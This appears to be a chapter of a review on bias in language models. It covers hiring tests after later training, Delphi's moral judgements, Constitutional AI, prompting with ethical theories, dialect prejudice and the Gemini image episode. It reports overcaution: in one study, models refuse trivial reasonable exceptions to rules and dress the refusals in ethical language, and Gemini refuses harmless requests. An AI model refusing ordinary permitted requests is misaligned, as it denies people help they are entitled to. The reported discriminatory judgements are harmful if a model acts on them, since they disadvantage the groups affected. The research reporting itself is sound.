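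A better test compares the same model before and after this later training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did this with ten downloadable models, having each choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The later training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. Such training can therefore introduce a new bias, in this case against a group that discrimination law protects, whereas over-correction would favour that group.

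The same training made the models better at matching skills to jobs and made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and most of the difference was due to age.

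## Language models given ethical principles

Anti-bias prompts tell a language model what to ignore, but they left large gaps in the most realistic hiring tests. Developers have also tried broader moral guidance, training models on people's moral judgements or on written principles, and researchers have named ethical theories in prompts. Some of this training lowered stereotyping scores on one test. In a study of dialect, however, training on human feedback improved what a model said about Black Americans but had no clear effect on how it judged people who write in a Black dialect.

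### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, released Delphi, a model trained to predict whether people would call an action right or wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training data as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans working online. Delphi learned to take context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On judgements held back from training, it agreed with the workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

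The design follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. The developers preferred this to writing rules because rules conflict. For instance, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one norm and follows another. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct the judgements, since many people may share the same prejudice.

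Users of the public demo soon found such prejudices. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reports that Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night" but gave a racist answer about a Black man. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi also rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* suggests that the answers favoured the rich too, because Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. The training data already included about 28,000 examples meant to teach the model to object to prejudice.

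Jiang and colleagues later measured the problem by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class and 0.6% for racial groups, and there were no errors for gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Many of the original errors may therefore reflect the fact that poor people often lack these rights, rather than a judgment that they should lack them.

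The perfect score on sexual orientation is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the human rights test did not use the mode that compared two statements. In that mode, the demo had ranked straight people above gay people. A model can give answers that support equal rights when asked directly and still rank one group above another when the question takes a different form.

To repair the model, the developers took about 78,000 questions from the demo, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Retraining on the corrections reduced the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. The developers also built a version that combines Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, uses Delphi to judge each part, and picks the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions among those judgments and the rules. The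 combined system rated "mass genocide for greater good" as wrong, whereas Delphi had rated it as neutral. It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on extreme questions like this and 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary ones. These figures do not measure bias between groups.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday decisions and that future systems will need both examples and principles. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole project, arguing that such a model can at best reproduce the opinions of the people who labelled its data, while ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted views. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of its labellers' demographic groups.

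Delphi's developers say that it only describes people's judgements, which they do not endorse. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that calls an action wrong is telling its users how to behave. Their reply is persuasive once someone acts on Delphi's answers. A landlord who turned away a Black applicant because of such an answer would be discriminating, even if Delphi had predicted average opinion correctly.

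### Training on written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method starts from a list of written principles instead of example judgements. The model being trained produces two responses to a prompt, and a model chooses between them using one of the principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Further training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the individual choices of paid raters.

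For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let the researchers include race. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable proposals, 275 remained.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

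consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 95% support in one group and 90% in the other scores about 0.86, while one with 95% and 60% support scores 0.57. The researchers kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72, so the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one.

This scoring method protects groups that vote differently from each other, but not necessarily racial minorities or disabled people. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two voting groups are disabled, and all of them reject a principle that everyone else supports. The principle scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily makes the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is fair when a minority is spread across both groups.

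Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own list, using the same data, settings and number of training steps. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text does not contain the answer. For example, the only information might be that a man and a woman applied for an engineering job. If the question is which of them is bad at maths, the correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. The model trained on public principles had a lower bias score than the other model in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models performed about equally well on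 general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

Because the two models differed only in their principles, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of principles can affect stereotyping. However, the researchers compared only one model of each kind, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary between training runs. Both models had principles, so the experiment also cannot show whether either list was better than none.

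The improvement may also come partly from a greater tendency to withhold judgement. The public-principles model declined to give political opinions more often than the other model, and declining to guess is the right response when a BBQ text lacks the answer. A model that has to choose five people from 50 applications doesn't have that option.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and limited to one country, and that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. In hiring, "be impartial" could mean ignoring a gap in someone's employment history or taking account of the disability that caused it, and the list gives no rule for choosing between them.

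### Naming an ethical theory in a prompt

A user can also tell a trained model which ethical theory to apply. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone decides whether to pull a lever that changes who or what a runaway trolley hits. Each model answered every problem under ten framings, one of which named no theory, for a total of 3,780 decisions, each with an explanation. The table gives the averages for seven of the framings.

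| Guidance in the prompt | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Utilitarianism (produce the best overall outcome) | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would) | 80% | 5% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| Deontology (follow moral duties) | 63% | 14% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

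Some framings changed the models' decisions a great deal. The fairness framing barely changed the average decision, but it brought the decisions closest to how people had voted on the same problems online. The duty framing produced the most contradictions. For example, a model might explain why it should never harm an innocent person and then choose to harm one.

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) found that ethical principles had almost no effect when the models also had a specific rule to follow. They gave 303 people and a range of models six scenarios in which following a policy exactly might be unreasonable. In one, a family earned a dollar more than the limit for welfare benefits, and 79.1% of the people approved the benefits. In another, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and 92.3% of the people were willing to pay $10.01.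 The models almost always refused such exceptions.

The researchers then told four of the models to reason from duties, consequences or virtues. The models used the vocabulary of each theory but usually still refused. When told to reason from consequences, GPT-4o answered that spending an extra cent might upset the friend and damage trust. It answered under the virtue instruction that refusing showed respect for the friend's wishes.

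These results are compatible with Ding and colleagues' because a trolley problem usually contains no rule, so the named theory is the main guidance the model has. When a prompt contains both a precise rule and a general theory, the models seem to follow the rule and use the theory to justify it. An employer that adds "be fair" to a strict list of requirements should therefore not expect the model to check whether the requirements are fair.

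Training had more effect than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that training models on examples of people's decisions made them more flexible, especially when the examples included people's reasons. Fifty such explanations were enough to improve the decisions of OpenAI's models in unrelated scenarios. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) trained a small model to reason according to one moral theory, and its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas moved towards that theory. But another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled which choice each theory supported, so the small model learned Claude's interpretation of the theories.

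It is also unclear how much of a moral theory such models represent internally. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found that three small models had separate internal patterns for questions about rules and questions about outcomes. Shi cautions that a model with these patterns has distinguished two ways of asking a question, not adopted a moral theory. On new wordings, a simple keyword search identified the question type 75% of the time, compared with 59% for a detector that read the model's internal activity.

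All four studies measure moral choices, not disparities between groups. A model that pulls the lever more often is not necessarily more or less likely to reject a Black applicant. To measure discrimination, researchers would need to give a model several theories in turn, have it judge matched applications for jobs, loans or medical care, and compare the gaps between groups under each theory. None of the four did this. The result would be hard to predict from the theory alone, because it also depends on how the principle is turned into a measurement. For example, the UK's liver score aimed to produce the most years of life, but it disadvantaged younger patients by counting only five of those years.

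### Judgements of dialect

Prompts and training can change what a model says about a group without changing how it treats members of that group. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The study gave 12 versions of five models short texts in the dialect or in standard American English and asked about the writer, without ever mentioning race in the prompts. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

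As in the paired-résumé tests, the texts in each matched pair differed in only one signal, here the dialect. For each text, the researchers measured the probability that the model would describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated the test with several wordings and with unmatched texts, where differences in topic could also affect the result.

The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard English. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide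 a case this way, so these figures show the direction of the bias but not its likely size in real decisions.

The study also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
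|---|---|---|
| When asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When judging writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The models' statements about African Americans (first row) improved substantially, but the small change in their judgements of the dialect (second row) could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues say that the training made the discrepancy worse. The difference between the rows did grow, from about 1.4 to 2.1, but because the statements improved, not because the judgements got worse. A developer who tests only the statements could wrongly conclude that the problem had been solved.

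The researchers suggest that the models learned prejudice about the dialect from the internet and that later training did not correct it. Common human feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two ways of writing equally. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against the people who used it.

Later tests still find the problem, though not in the newest models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. Even when the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated the standard English version higher on positive traits such as intelligence and politeness. The formality of the writing may partly explain some ratings, such as those for sophistication, but it is a less convincing explanation for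 differences in perceived laziness.

The gaps mostly grew when a model was given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. Employers often ask a model to rank applicants against each other, so tests that score one application at a time may understate the bias. But other versions of the Llama model did not consistently show this increase, so it may depend on the model.

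Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When the model rated them side by side, the training narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for the other eight. Instructing the model to rate fairly sometimes worked better than the training, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs.

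A related preference appears when models continue a piece of text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that standard English continuations were more predictable to all of them, even after a passage in African American English. When choosing between two continuations of such a passage, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. The test concerns writing rather than judgements of people, but it suggests that a model helping to edit an application could remove the writer's dialect without being asked.

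### Word associations

Psychologists have long used association tests to detect biases that people do not state openly. Bai and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. Their 2024 paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, argues that most bias tests measure only blatant prejudice, which developers have already trained models to avoid.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a study in which a model receives a list of words, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and pairs each one with one of two options, such as the names John and Sara. Most of the models that passed explicit tests of bias still produced stereotyped pairings, including racist and sexist ones. ChatGPT produced biased pairings but immediately pointed out the bias when asked whether it could be wrong.

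*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used an association test on seven models, with positive and negative words about subjects such as morality, crime and appearance. The models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" (not transgender), although they showed no bias when the researchers asked them explicitly.

These results are weaker evidence of discrimination than the dialect study. The test makes a model choose one of two options for every word, even when neither fits, so the model may use stereotypes it has learned about just to complete the task. That does not establish that it would use them to reject an applicant. The results do show that asking a model whether it is biased is a poor way to find out.

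### When treating everyone the same is a mistake

A model can also apply a fairness principle where it does not belong. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

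The instruction to vary the people in generated images had a reasonable aim. A request for a picture of a doctor doesn't specify race or sex, and the instruction corrected the stereotype of always drawing a white man. But a request for soldiers in a particular army at a particular time does carry information about who they were, so the same instruction produced false pictures.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Wang, Phan, Ho and Koyejo, examines the same mistake in text. Most fairness tests reward a model for treating groups identically, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. For example, US law on compulsory military service applies to men and not to women. The researchers call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They tested ten models with about 16,000 questions.

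They separate questions of fact, such as what the law on military service says, from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. A model can get a question of fact wrong, but judging its answer to a question of value depends partly on whose values the test uses. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences between groups. A developer who tests only for equal treatment could therefore count a model's wrong answer about the law as an improvement in fairness.
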